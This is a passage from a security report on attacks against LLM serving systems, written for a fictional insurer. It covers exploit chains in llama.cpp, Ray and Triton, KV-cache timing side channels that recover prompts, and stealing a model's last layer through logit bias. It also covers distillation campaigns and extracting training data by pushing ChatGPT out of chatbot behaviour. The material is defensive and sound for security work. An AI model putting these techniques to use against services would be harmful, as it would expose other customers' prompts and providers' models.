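Malformed messages can still compromise a server that doesn't use pickle. llama.cpp, an engine written in C and C++, can spread a model over several machines with an optional RPC server, which lets a program on one machine request operations on another. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that the server skipped a bounds check when copying to a tensor with zero elements, so the copy could overwrite memory outside the intended buffer. A caller could also find out where the server's buffers were and so choose what to overwrite.

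llama.cpp's RPC server has no authentication, so anyone who could reach its port could exploit CVE-2026-137567 to crash it or possibly run code. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 but affects only machines that run the RPC server. The maintainers released a fix on 24 November 2026, two days before VulnCheck disclosed the flaw, and Faisal found no reports of attacks.

The maintainers had already called the RPC server "fragile and insecure" in their documentation and told users to keep it off open networks and out of sensitive environments. Faisal cites an independent analysis listing three critical flaws in the server within about five weeks. The insurer shouldn't use the server for policyholders' statements, even with the latest fix.

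An attacker may not need a programming error to exploit Ray, which runs user-submitted programs across the cluster. According to Hammouchi and Lenzini, Ray's documentation describes its control dashboard as unauthenticated by design. Attackers exploited open Ray clusters in ShadowRay, a campaign that became public in 2024. Lumelsky mentions cryptocurrency mining as one of the campaign's uses. Ray's interface is meant to run submitted programs, so the operator has to restrict who can reach it.

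A firewall around the cluster doesn't protect Ray on a developer's computer. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* describes CVE-2025-62593, which a web page could exploit through DNS rebinding. Ray tried to reject browser requests by checking whether the User-Agent header, which normally identifies the browser, began with "Mozilla". Attackers could get around that check in Firefox and Safari. CISA reported active exploitation and gave US federal agencies three days to fix the flaw. This attack goes through a developer's browser, while ShadowRay used clusters exposed to the internet, so blocking one attack doesn't block the other.

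### From an error message to control of Triton

*Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, from the security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers took control of an entire Triton server through an internal channel between two processes on one machine. They combined a revealing error message with a missing ownership check.

Triton's Python backend has a C++ component that receives inference requests and a separate "stub" process that runs the model's Python code. The two exchange data through shared memory, a region of memory that both can read and write. Each region's name includes a long random identifier that an outsider couldn't realistically guess, so keeping the name secret provided some protection.

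The researchers sent the server an unusually large request. When the backend couldn't enlarge its shared memory, it returned an error containing the region's full name. This error might look minor, because the name doesn't reveal any customer's data or let an outsider connect to the region directly.

Triton also lets clients use shared memory for their own inputs and outputs, which avoids copying large tensors. A client registers a region by name, then tells Triton to read from it or write to it. Triton didn't check whether the region belonged to the client, so a client that registered the name from the error message could use ordinary inference requests to read and change the Python backend's private memory.

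That memory also held the messages between the two processes and data structures containing pointers (memory addresses). According to Wiz, an attacker could corrupt a pointer to reach memory outside the region, or insert false messages for the backend to process, and either could be a step towards running code. An attacker who gained control of the server could steal models, read requests and alter answers, despite having started without a credential.

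Wiz withheld the details of the last step, so readers can't reproduce the full takeover from its post. But NVIDIA confirms, in a description reproduced in OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), that one of the flaws allows an out-of-bounds write, which might lead to code execution. A Wiz researcher told Dataconomy (2025) that there was no evidence of real attacks at the time.

SecurityWeek reports that NVIDIA rated two of the three flaws high and the other medium. An organisation that fixed them in order of score might have left one for later, without knowing how it helped an attacker use the others. The analyst should instead check whether an error message reveals something that another function accepts. An ownership check on shared memory would have broken this chain even if the error message had remained.

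Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published fixes on 4 August. Operators need version 25.07 or later of both Triton and the Python backend. Those who don't serve Python models may also be affected, because several other backends depend on the Python one.

Remote customers such as the insurer's garages can't share memory with Triton, so the gateway can also block the routes for registering shared memory. To test the fix, the analyst sends an oversized request to a test copy and confirms that the error contains no internal names. The analyst then tries to register a shared-memory region that belongs to the server, and the server should reject the request.

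### Patch state in late November 2026

| Software | Versions or deployments at risk | Fix or remaining action | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2025-30165 | Deployments on the old V0 engine | Use the newer V1 engine | Lumelsky |
| TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-23254 | Releases without HMAC validation | Use a release that has it | Lumelsky |
| Sarathi-Serve | Unpatched in November 2025 | Isolate it or stop using it | Lumelsky |
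| SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | Before 0.5.10, with either affected feature on | Upgrade to 0.5.10 or later | CERT/CC |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-14890 | Deployments with the backup feature on | Turn the feature off until the project confirms a fix | INCIBE |
| LightLLM, CVE-2026-26220 | 1.1.0 and earlier, in prefill-decode mode | Isolate the coordinating node and confirm a fix with the project | Aqua Security |
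| KTransformers, CVE-2026-63767 | Through 0.6.3 | Use a build that includes commit def0f93 | OSV |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-76850 | From 0.9.2 up to but not including 0.16.0 | Upgrade to 0.16.0 or later | VulnCheck |
| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | Multi-machine deployments with a reachable port | Isolate the port and confirm the code change | vuln.today |
| llama.cpp, CVE-2026-137567 | Builds b11450 to b12657, with the RPC server running | Upgrade to b12658 or later | Faisal |
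| Ray, CVE-2025-62593 | Before 2.52.0 | Upgrade to 2.52.0 or later | SC Media |

### Who should isolate the internal ports?

Ray and llama.cpp leave isolation to the operator for practical reasons. A developer can't know which machines belong to a customer's cluster, and encrypting several gigabytes of cache for each long prompt takes time and processing power. From this point of view, if a stranger can reach an internal port, the mistake is in the deployment, not the software.

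Hammouchi and Lenzini cite Ollama as a counterexample. Its instructions for setting it up for several users involve opening it to the network. With that setup, attackers could exploit an earlier flaw, Probllama, remotely and with root privileges.

A disagreement between vLLM's developers and PyTorch's maintainers makes it harder to hold operators solely responsible. The developers intended vLLM's KV cache transfer component to listen only on a private address set by the operator. But the component used TCPStore, a PyTorch tool for coordinating processes, which listened on every interface regardless of that address. PyTorch's maintainers considered this behaviour intentional. vLLM's component also unpickled the messages it received, so anyone who could reach the open port could run code.

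OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* credits three parties with independently reporting the problem and lists vLLM versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 as affected. Version 0.8.5 restricts the socket to the configured private interface. In earlier affected versions, an operator could set a private address correctly and still have a port open to other networks. Only checking the running machine for open ports or adding a firewall rule would have helped.

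Operators have to decide which machines may communicate, but developers can prevent many accidental exposures by making software listen only on loopback by default, which doesn't slow it down. This default doesn't protect a cluster whose machines need to reach each other, because the operator has to open the port to use the feature, as with LMCache's socket. Developers of multi-machine software should therefore also provide authentication between machines, even if some operators choose not to use it on isolated, high-speed links.

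### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network policy | Connections from containers that don't need a port | Attacks from a container that the policy allows | From the photo classifier's container, try every port on the language model's workers. All connections should fail. |
| Mutual TLS | Messages from programs without an approved certificate | Malformed messages from a compromised worker | Connect without a certificate, then with a valid one that belongs to another service. The worker should refuse both before reading a message. |
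| Data-only message formats | Code execution through pickle | Memory errors, and harmful commands in a valid format | Send a test copy a harmless pickled object that would create an empty file, in every message type. No file should appear. |
| Unprivileged processes | Some changes to the machine after a break-in | Access to prompts and weights in the process's own memory | Under the worker's account, try to change the model store and read another service's keys. Both should fail. |
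| Blocked outbound traffic | Connections to attackers' servers | Theft through replies to permitted requests | From a worker, try to reach an outside test server by name and by address. Neither attempt should succeed. |

A network policy sets which containers may connect to which ports. It is usually the quickest control to add because the operator doesn't have to change the engine, and it would limit access to LMCache, Ray and llama.cpp. The rules have no effect if the cluster's networking software doesn't enforce them, so the analyst has to test them by attempting real connections, not only read the configuration.

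An HMAC is simpler than mutual TLS, but it doesn't hide the contents of messages, and every program with the shared key can create valid messages. With either method, the receiver has to finish the check before it unpickles anything. Ordinary TLS doesn't cover RDMA transfers, so operators who use RDMA need a separate network for it or another form of encryption.

Data-only formats remove the cause of the ShadowMQ flaws, but developers have to use them for every message type, including extensions like LMCache's. If an operator can't change the format, mutual TLS at least reduces the number of programs that can exploit it.

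Running processes without root and restricting outbound connections limit the damage after an attacker gets in. A worker can usually run without root, but it still has to read the weights and prompts. Outbound rules would hinder the LMDeploy attack, in which the engine might connect to an attacker's machine. Hammouchi and Lenzini configured their decoy's operating system to block outbound connections from the account that ran the service, so even a faulty program couldn't contact the outside. A real multi-machine engine needs exceptions for its own workers and storage.

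The insurer should start by removing the RPC server and any unused features that open ports, then apply network policies and outbound rules to the rest. It can add mutual TLS once it knows which connections the cluster needs. After each change, the analyst should repeat the access tests and send an ordinary claim through the system. The claim is needed because a rule that blocks traffic between workers would pass the access tests but stop the service.

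## Checking that customers sharing a server are kept apart

One customer can learn something about another even when every control described so far works as intended. At the insurer, two garages with valid keys send ordinary requests to the same language model and share its KV cache. The engine never returns one garage's text to the other, but it responds faster when it can reuse stored results, and either garage can measure the difference.

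### How a fast answer confirms a guess

Suppose garage A sends a repair report, and the engine keeps the report's blocks in the cache. Garage B then sends a report containing text it suspects A has used. If the two prompts match from the first token, prefix sharing lets the engine reuse A's blocks and start answering B sooner. B can request a one-token answer, so most of the processing time goes into reading the prompt. A fast answer then suggests that someone recently sent the same text.

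The guess has to match from the beginning. With vLLM's chained hashes, one wrong token causes a cache miss for its block and every later block. So B can't easily discover an unknown report this way, but it can test a short list of possibilities, such as ten registration numbers in an otherwise standard form.

The time saved may be small compared with ordinary variation in network delay and server load. In an invented example, the insurer's analyst sets up two test accounts. The first sends 1,000 tokens of random text, and the second sends the same text and measures the time to the first token. The average is 120 ms for text that the first account has already sent and 180 ms for new text. Individual readings vary with a standard deviation of 40 ms, so a reading of 140 ms could easily come from either group. Averaging n readings reduces the standard deviation to 40/√n. If the noise follows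 a normal distribution and the analyst uses 150 ms as the dividing line, the results are:

| Readings averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ms | 23% |
| 4 | 20 ms | 7% |
| 16 | 10 ms | 0.1% |

The analyst can take 16 readings because each uses new random text. An attacker testing a single guess has a harder task, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache and later attempts may hit the attacker's own copy. To get another independent reading, the attacker has to wait until the engine drops the text and the victim sends it again.

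### What an audit of commercial services found

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on 17 commercial providers in September and early October 2024. For each test, they used prompts of 5,000 random letters and collected 250 response times for prompts that should have been in the cache and 250 for prompts that should not. They compared the two sets with a statistical test and reported caching only if a difference that large had less than a one in 100 million chance of arising without caching.

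An audit of 17 providers detected caching at 8, and 7 of those shared a cache between unrelated customers. The seven included OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, which shared a cache this way only for an embedding model. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within an organisation, as OpenAI's documentation stated.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. The audit therefore describes the services as they were in late 2024. Sun and Xiao report in *Where the Savings Go* (2026) that commercial APIs now share caches only within an organisation, workspace or account.

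However, a reseller or an application may send requests from thousands of people through one account, so the provider sees them all as the same caller. The insurer has the same problem in its own cluster if its gateway forwards requests to the engine without identifying the garage that sent them.

The audit can miss cache hits, so a negative result is not conclusive. DeepSeek's responses reported how many tokens came from the cache, so Gu and colleagues knew they had produced cache hits, but they found no difference in timing. In experiments on three of the providers, hits also became harder to distinguish from misses as the prompts got shorter, until classification was no better than chance.

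### From confirming a guess to recovering a text

An attacker who could test every possible next token might recover a prompt one token at a time. Gu and colleagues tried this and failed, because they could not reliably detect one more cached token and a single mistake makes every later guess useless. They described the attacks demonstrated earlier in laboratories as unlikely to be practical threats.

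PromptPeek, an attack that Wu, Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, avoids much of the noise by observing the order of replies. Some engines can give priority to requests whose opening matches the most text in the cache. The attacker sends a guess among dummy requests, and a correct guess moves ahead of them. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the attack's reported success rates as 99% for a user's input, 98% for a template and 95% for a whole prompt. The attack needed 148 to 306 requests per token. Recovering a 200-token report would take roughly 30,000 to 61,000 requests, and the victim's text would have to remain in the cache throughout. Request limits make this much harder, although an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts.

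Sun and Xiao's attack works with the more common first-come, first-served scheduling. It can confirm a guess with one attempt, but it doesn't recover unknown text. When an engine skips part of a prompt by reusing earlier work, every request waiting behind it also finishes earlier. On an otherwise idle vLLM server, reusing 1,024 tokens made all 16 waiting requests finish 68 to 69 ms sooner. The attacker surrounds a guess with small requests of its own and counts the engine's passes until they finish.

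When load was at most half of one server's capacity, this attack detected cached texts of 256 tokens or more with an "advantage" of at least 0.98. Advantage is the rate of "cached" answers when the text was cached minus the rate when it was not. The attacker still needs good guesses, because if only one guess in 1,000 were in the cache, the measured error rates would guarantee only a 14% chance that a positive answer was right. The attack also weakened on busier servers, partly because the engine had already dropped the victim's text from the cache.

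Gu and colleagues had suggested hiding the leak by delaying cache hits until they look like misses, which would still save the provider computing time. This makes no difference to Sun and Xiao's attack, which never uses the response to the guess. Adding random delays to every response helps only if the delays are long. To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, the average delay had to be between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds, depending on the length of the text and the arrangement of requests.

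### Reading answers from the size of encrypted packets

Someone who watches a customer's network traffic can learn about the answers that customer receives without an account on the service. Many services send an answer token by token as the model produces it. Encryption hides each token but not the size of the packet that carries it, so a packet with one token reveals roughly how many characters the token has. Weiss and colleagues (2024) used the sequence of token lengths to guess the text. They reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%, according to a survey by Zhou and colleagues.

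Providers can make packet sizes less informative by adding random padding or sending several tokens together. Cloudflare, which runs models for its customers, added padding in March 2024. But hiding individual token lengths isn't always enough. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft used the pattern of packet sizes and arrival times to recognise conversations on a chosen topic. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding a field of random text of varying length to their streamed responses.

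To check a service, the analyst records the encrypted traffic for a known answer and confirms that the packet sizes don't match the lengths of the answer's tokens. An operator whose users don't need to see text appear gradually can prevent most of this leak by sending the whole answer at once. The insurer can do this without any loss because its claims program reads only finished summaries.

### Four ways to lose a prompt on one machine

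Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, examined serving software that people often run on their own computers. They divided a prompt's path into four confidentiality boundaries: loading the model, clearing memory after a request, storing files, and separating the server's clients. They tested the last three with canaries, which are random identifiers placed in prompts. They first confirmed that the canary was absent from the memory or files they were about to search. If it turned up there later, they knew which request it came from.

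| Boundary | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Malformed model files, including more than 12 million automatic test runs in 24 hours | No crash, and no malformed file loaded |
| Lifetime | Twelve users in turn on one server, then a copy of its memory | Prompts from 11 of the 12 users remained |
| Persistence | A search of logs and other files kept by LM Studio and Ollama | LM Studio had logged prompts; no copies in Ollama's files |
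| Isolation | One client tries to restore another's saved conversation | Succeeded in 200 of 200 trials |

The first result covers only the files the researchers tried. They cite flaws reported in 2026 in llama.cpp's code for the same file format, so a day without a crash is weak evidence of safety.

The most direct failure is in how llama.cpp's server isolates clients. The server can save the state of a conversation and restore it later, if the operator turns on this feature. It checked that the caller had a valid key but not that the caller owned the saved conversation, so a second client could load the first client's state by supplying its identifier. The model then repeated the first client's secret in 126 of the 200 trials. The rate ranged from 1 in 50 for Phi-4 to 50 in 50 for both Gemma and Qwen. Isolation has failed even when the model doesn't repeat the secret, because the first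 client's state is already loaded.

Operators can leave conversation saving turned off, block its route at a proxy, or run a separate server for each customer. To test a fix, the analyst saves a conversation containing a canary under one account and tries to restore it under another. The server should reject the request before the model produces any text.

For the prompts left in memory, Ibrahim and colleagues assumed a different attacker, a program running under the same user account as the server. That is plausible on a desktop computer, but a remote customer has no such direct access. A flaw like the one in Ollama's file loader, which copied nearby memory into a new model, could still expose the prompts to a remote caller.

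The leftover copies come from ordinary processing. The server makes copies of a prompt as it reads the request, fills in the chat template and prepares the model's input. When it frees that memory, the contents stay there until something overwrites them. After 12 users had sent prompts, the researchers found 110 copies. Clearing the KV cache and some other structures reduced this to 78, which still included prompts from 11 users. Clearing the cache changed the average response time by less than 0.6%, so the difficulty was finding every copy, not the time spent erasing them.

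Moving part of the computation to a GPU did not remove the copies in ordinary memory. After the server process stopped, the researchers found no copies in the memory regions they examined, but they could not tell whether the physical memory had been erased. Restarting the server between customers may reduce the risk, but the operator then has to wait for the model to reload.

LM Studio logged the canaries because a setting called `logSensitiveData` was on in the version tested. They were still readable in the log days later. After the researchers turned the setting off and restarted the program, new canaries did not appear in the log. An analyst should repeat the search after each update, which may change the defaults.

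The study also measured cache timing on llama.cpp. Timing completely distinguished cached prompts from new ones for all four models, even over a real internet connection. The gaps ranged from about 0.8 seconds for one model to 2.7 seconds for Gemma. They were this large because the researchers used modest hardware, which reads prompts slowly. The gap would usually be smaller on a data-centre server.

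A simulation of worse network delays probably labels Gemma's results as Phi-4's. It lists Phi-4 as the easiest model to attack on a poor connection, but Gemma has by far the largest gap, and the numbers given for Phi-4 match what Gemma's gap would produce. This doesn't affect the direct measurements.

### From a container to the GPU host

Some GPU providers let customers run their own software in containers on shared machines. All containers on a machine use the same operating system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. A customer who escapes from a container and gains control of the host can read other customers' prompts and model weights, even if each serving engine keeps its own users apart.

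The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to a host's GPUs, and has to do part of this work on the host with high privileges while a container starts. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in this process with a severity of 9.0. One of the toolkit's start-up helpers accepted environment variables from the container's image, the package of files from which the container starts. Such variables can make a program load additional code, so someone who controlled the image could make the helper run code from the container as root on the host.

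The attacker needed to start an image of their choice on a GPU machine. Some cloud services routinely let customers do this, but the insurer's garages can only send photos and reports. The insurer would be exposed through an image that someone else supplied or that was altered in the insurer's own build process.

Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of the NVIDIA GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters, fix the flaw. Operators who can't upgrade can turn off the affected helper. The analyst should check the version on each GPU host, since rebuilding the containers doesn't update software outside them. Providers that run strangers' images should also place each customer in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. An attacker who escapes the container is then still inside that customer's virtual machine and needs another flaw to reach the host.

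### What separation costs

The simplest protection against cache timing attacks is a separate cache for each tenant. vLLM supports this with a salt, a value that the engine includes in the first block's hash so that requests with different salts never share a block. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) dates the feature to vLLM 0.9. The gateway should set the salt from the authenticated account and overwrite any value in the request. Otherwise, a caller who learned another tenant's salt could send it and share that tenant's cache.

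Researchers disagree about how much speed is lost when each user has a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep much of the benefit, since different users rarely send the same long opening. *CachePrune* (2026), which proposes sharing only text that isn't sensitive, argues that ending sharing between users removes most of the gain. Chu and colleagues' measurements suggest that the loss depends on the requests. In one collection of long conversations, users could reuse 31% of their own earlier text and 9% of other people's. In a set of standard tasks, the figures were 0% and 63%.

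Their own system, SafeKV, tries to recover some of the lost speed. It keeps each new cache block private while pattern rules, a small language model and, in doubtful cases, the main model check it for personal information. It then shares the blocks they classify as safe. SafeKV also monitors how people use shared blocks and makes a block private again if that use looks suspicious.

In tests with multi-turn chats, separate caches increased the time to the first token by 50% for a large Qwen model and 118% for DeepSeek-R1. SafeKV reduced those increases to 12% and 34%. Across the workloads tested, it processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as separate caches did. On average, an attacker failed to distinguish cached sensitive text in more than 94% of the observation periods.

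That protection figure needs a stronger test. Chu and colleagues describe an attacker who adapts to the system, but their evaluation uses repeated guesses modelled on earlier attacks. They don't test an attacker who studies SafeKV's detectors and looks for valuable information they would pass as harmless. For example, a repair report might reveal a garage's prices without containing a name or telephone number. Sun and Xiao point out that any text SafeKV shares remains detectable, and their attack needs only one guess, so a monitor that waits for a suspicious pattern may react too late. Chu and colleagues also describe the monitor's rule inconsistently. One passage treats unusually many users per cache hit as suspicious, and another treats unusually few as suspicious.

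*CacheSolidarity* (2026) isolates text only after suspicious reuse. Sun and Xiao's test detected the first shared hit, before isolation began, with an advantage of about 0.98. CacheSolidarity's isolation markers also affected later response times, which created a second leak.

Dedicated machines remove the shared cache, memory and host. They also cost the most when a customer sends few requests, because the GPUs sit idle between them.

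Confidential computing protects customers from the operator of the machine. The processor encrypts the contents of memory and produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running, which a customer can check before sending data. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured an overhead below 7% for most typical language model queries, mainly from moving encrypted data between the processor and the GPU. Large models and long inputs had almost no overhead. But the provider has to offer this protection. Zhou and colleagues found no hardware or cryptographic defence against providers that a customer could adopt alone.

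Attackers with physical access can defeat some of these systems. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) placed a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. By observing encrypted memory traffic, they extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems and could forge attestations, including those customers rely on when using NVIDIA's protected GPUs. The attack requires control of the machine's software as well as access to its hardware, so a thief on the internet could not carry it out, but a dishonest data-centre operator might.

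| Choice | What it protects against | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cache per tenant | Cache timing between tenants | Leftover memory, saved conversations and container escape | Repeated computation of shared text |
| Selective sharing | Timing leaks of text it correctly keeps private | Text it wrongly considers safe | Some repeated computation, plus the detectors |
| Dedicated machines | Other customers on the same server or host | The provider, and observers on the network | Idle hardware |
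| Confidential computing | An operator who tries to read memory through software | Timing between tenants inside one protected engine, and physical attacks | Supported hardware and some delay |

For the insurer, the best place to start is a separate salt for each garage. The garages' prompts all begin with the insurer's instructions, so with separate caches the engine stores those instructions once per garage. At the block size calculated earlier, 1,000 tokens take about 330 megabytes in a model with 80 layers, or 66 gigabytes for 200 garages active at the same time. The engine can drop the copies for inactive garages, but each garage's first request after returning will be slower.

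After adding the salts, the analyst repeats the timing test with texts several thousand tokens long. When one garage sends text that another garage has already sent, the average time should be the same as for new text. When a garage resends its own text, the response should still be faster, which confirms that the cache is working and the test can detect a hit.

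## What permitted queries give away about the model and its data

A garage that sends a photo and gets back "repairable" has received what the insurer meant to give it. If the garage keeps 20,000 photos with their labels, it can train its own classifier that gives mostly the same answers. Authentication doesn't reveal how a caller will use the answers, and the tests so far would find nothing wrong, because the key is valid, the files are harmless and the garage has seen no other customer's data.

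A model's answers depend on its weights, which depend on the training data, so a caller who collects enough answers can learn something about both. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) distinguishes two aims in model extraction. The first is accuracy, which requires a copy that does a task about as well as the original, and the second is fidelity, which requires a copy that gives the same output for every input. In practice, fidelity means recovering the weights or an equivalent set of numbers.

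### Recovering the last layer exactly

A language model's last step starts from a hidden vector g, which holds h numbers computed from the text so far. The model multiplies g by a matrix W with l rows and h columns to get l scores, one for each token in its vocabulary:

z = Wg.

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the hidden vector has entries. One LLaMA model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden width h of 4,096, so its score vectors have 32,000 entries but can vary in at most 4,096 independent ways.

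In a toy model with four tokens and a width of two, let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores (visible to the caller) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3, 2, −5) |

C's scores are twice A's minus B's. Every other prompt will also produce a combination of A's and B's scores, so a caller who sees only the last column can conclude that the width is two.

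The caller can recover most of the last layer from the same scores. Placed side by side, A's and B's scores form a matrix Q with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). Q equals WH, where H is the unknown 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the two hidden vectors, so the caller knows W up to a linear transformation. More prompts can't determine the transformation, because a model with last layer WH, and H⁻¹g in place of each hidden vector g, would give the same scores.

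In a real model, rounding errors add a small independent component to every score vector. The attacker therefore collects more than h vectors and looks for a sharp drop between the large directions of variation and the tiny ones caused by rounding. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models and recovered the width to within one for five. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

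The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned a score for every token. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let callers set a logit bias, a number added to the scores of chosen tokens. Developers use logit bias to keep answers within a required format, for example. But a caller could use it to push any token into the top five and so learn its score. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the last layers of two production models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They recovered only the width of two versions of GPT-3.5, for $200 and $800, and estimated that the full layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct.

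OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues don't list the changes, but they say the changes resemble their own proposals, which mainly restrict logit bias and its use with log-probabilities. In 2023, OpenAI had already removed a related combination that returned log-probabilities for the caller's own prompt.

The stolen layer has limited value. In the LLaMA example it would contain about 131 million numbers, roughly 2% of a model with 7 billion weights. Its width gives a rough idea of the size of the whole model, which some providers keep secret, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences. They also found no obvious way to reach the next layer, because the computation before the last step is nonlinear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) attributes this to a limit on what the outputs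 can reveal rather than to an undiscovered technique.

The method doesn't work on the insurer's photo classifier because it needs more outputs than hidden dimensions, and the classifier returns only two scores from a layer with hundreds of dimensions. Other methods can recover entire networks, but only small ones of a simple design, so someone who wants the classifier would do better to imitate it.

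### Training a copy on the answers

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) separates authorised distillation from the adversarial kind. In both cases, the student's owner collects prompts that cover the desired skill, sends them to the teacher, discards poor answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Someone who copies an image classifier can also use the private copy to prepare photos that mislead the original.

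Early results suggested that copies of language models were less capable than they seemed. In the 2023 paper *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the copies competitive with ChatGPT, but the copies had learned its style more than its capability. On tasks that the collected answers didn't cover well, they closed little or none of the gap between the original open models and ChatGPT.

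A newer experiment suggests that this depends on what the student model can already do. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, fine-tuned small models on worked mathematics problems. A Qwen model gained 9.8 percentage points on a school mathematics test from 100 examples and no more from 900, so it probably already had the skill and learned only how to format its answers. A weaker model, SmolLM2-360M, started at 3.5% and gained 7.5 points from 1,000 examples, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000. Those gains were measured on one test with a very small student, and the training answers came from a published dataset rather than a live commercial model.

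A student model can learn more from reasoning traces, the working that many newer models write before they answer, than from a finished answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is likely why Google stopped showing users Gemini's traces.

### The campaigns that laboratories reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. It reported larger figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

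| Laboratory that Anthropic names | Exchanges it reports | Period | Accounts it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Over 16 million | Before late February 2026 | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | More than 3,500 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | Not given |
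| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | More than 1,500 |

These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors, and outsiders can't check the counts or attributions without its traffic logs. The February post also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls, which Anthropic supports. For Alibaba, Anthropic separately describes a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, so the figure of "more than 3,500" may cover only the busiest period.

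OpenAI has made similar allegations, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and Khilar cites a Google report of a campaign with more than 100,000 prompts. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), three US agencies accused six Chinese companies in a joint advisory of extracting billions of tokens since 2024. The advisory makes it more likely that the campaigns happened, though the agencies may have relied partly on the laboratories' evidence.

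None of these totals measures how much capability the student models gained. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges during one ten-day period to clean data it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work. According to a White House memorandum described in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the copies don't reach the originals' full capabilities.

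The figures are more useful for judging limits on individual accounts. If 3,500 accounts sent Alibaba's 151 million requests over three months, each sent about 470 a day, which a busy developer's application could easily match. Moonshot's requests would be harder to catch with such limits. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts is about six per account per day, fewer than many people send to a chatbot. Some accounts in these campaigns used stolen keys, but the traffic would have looked the same if the laboratories had bought the keys.

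### Text and records from the training set

Answers can also contain training data, because a language model memorises some passages word for word. Zhou and colleagues list extracting training data from production models among known attacks on language model services. In the best-known case, Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT in 2023 and extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). An unusual request made the model stop behaving like a chatbot and produce text like its original training data. The researchers confirmed the passages by finding them in a large collection of web text. ChatGPT's later training as a chatbot had made such output rare but had not removed the memorised text from the weights.

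Models are much more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. In a 2022 paper on removing duplicates from training data, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Removing duplicates is therefore an easy first step, with almost no loss to honest users, though the model may still reproduce a passage that appeared only once.

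Membership inference asks a narrower question, whether a particular record was in the training set. The attacker already has the record. A model tends to give higher probability to text it trained on, but it also gives high probability to ordinary phrases, so the attacker compares it with a reference model that did not train on the record:

score(x) = log p(x) under the target model − log p(x) under the reference model.

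A high score suggests that x was in the training set. The attack works best when the API returns log-probabilities for x.

Membership inference barely works on pretraining data, the large general collection that a model learns from first. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues tested several attacks on open models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, and in most settings the attacks did little better than chance. Training uses each record only about once among a vast number of others, so one record leaves little trace. Members and non-members are also hard to tell apart because a text outside the training set may share many phrases with texts inside it. Duan and colleagues found that some apparent successes came from comparing older members with newer non-members, which tests whether a text is recent rather than whether it was in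 the training set.

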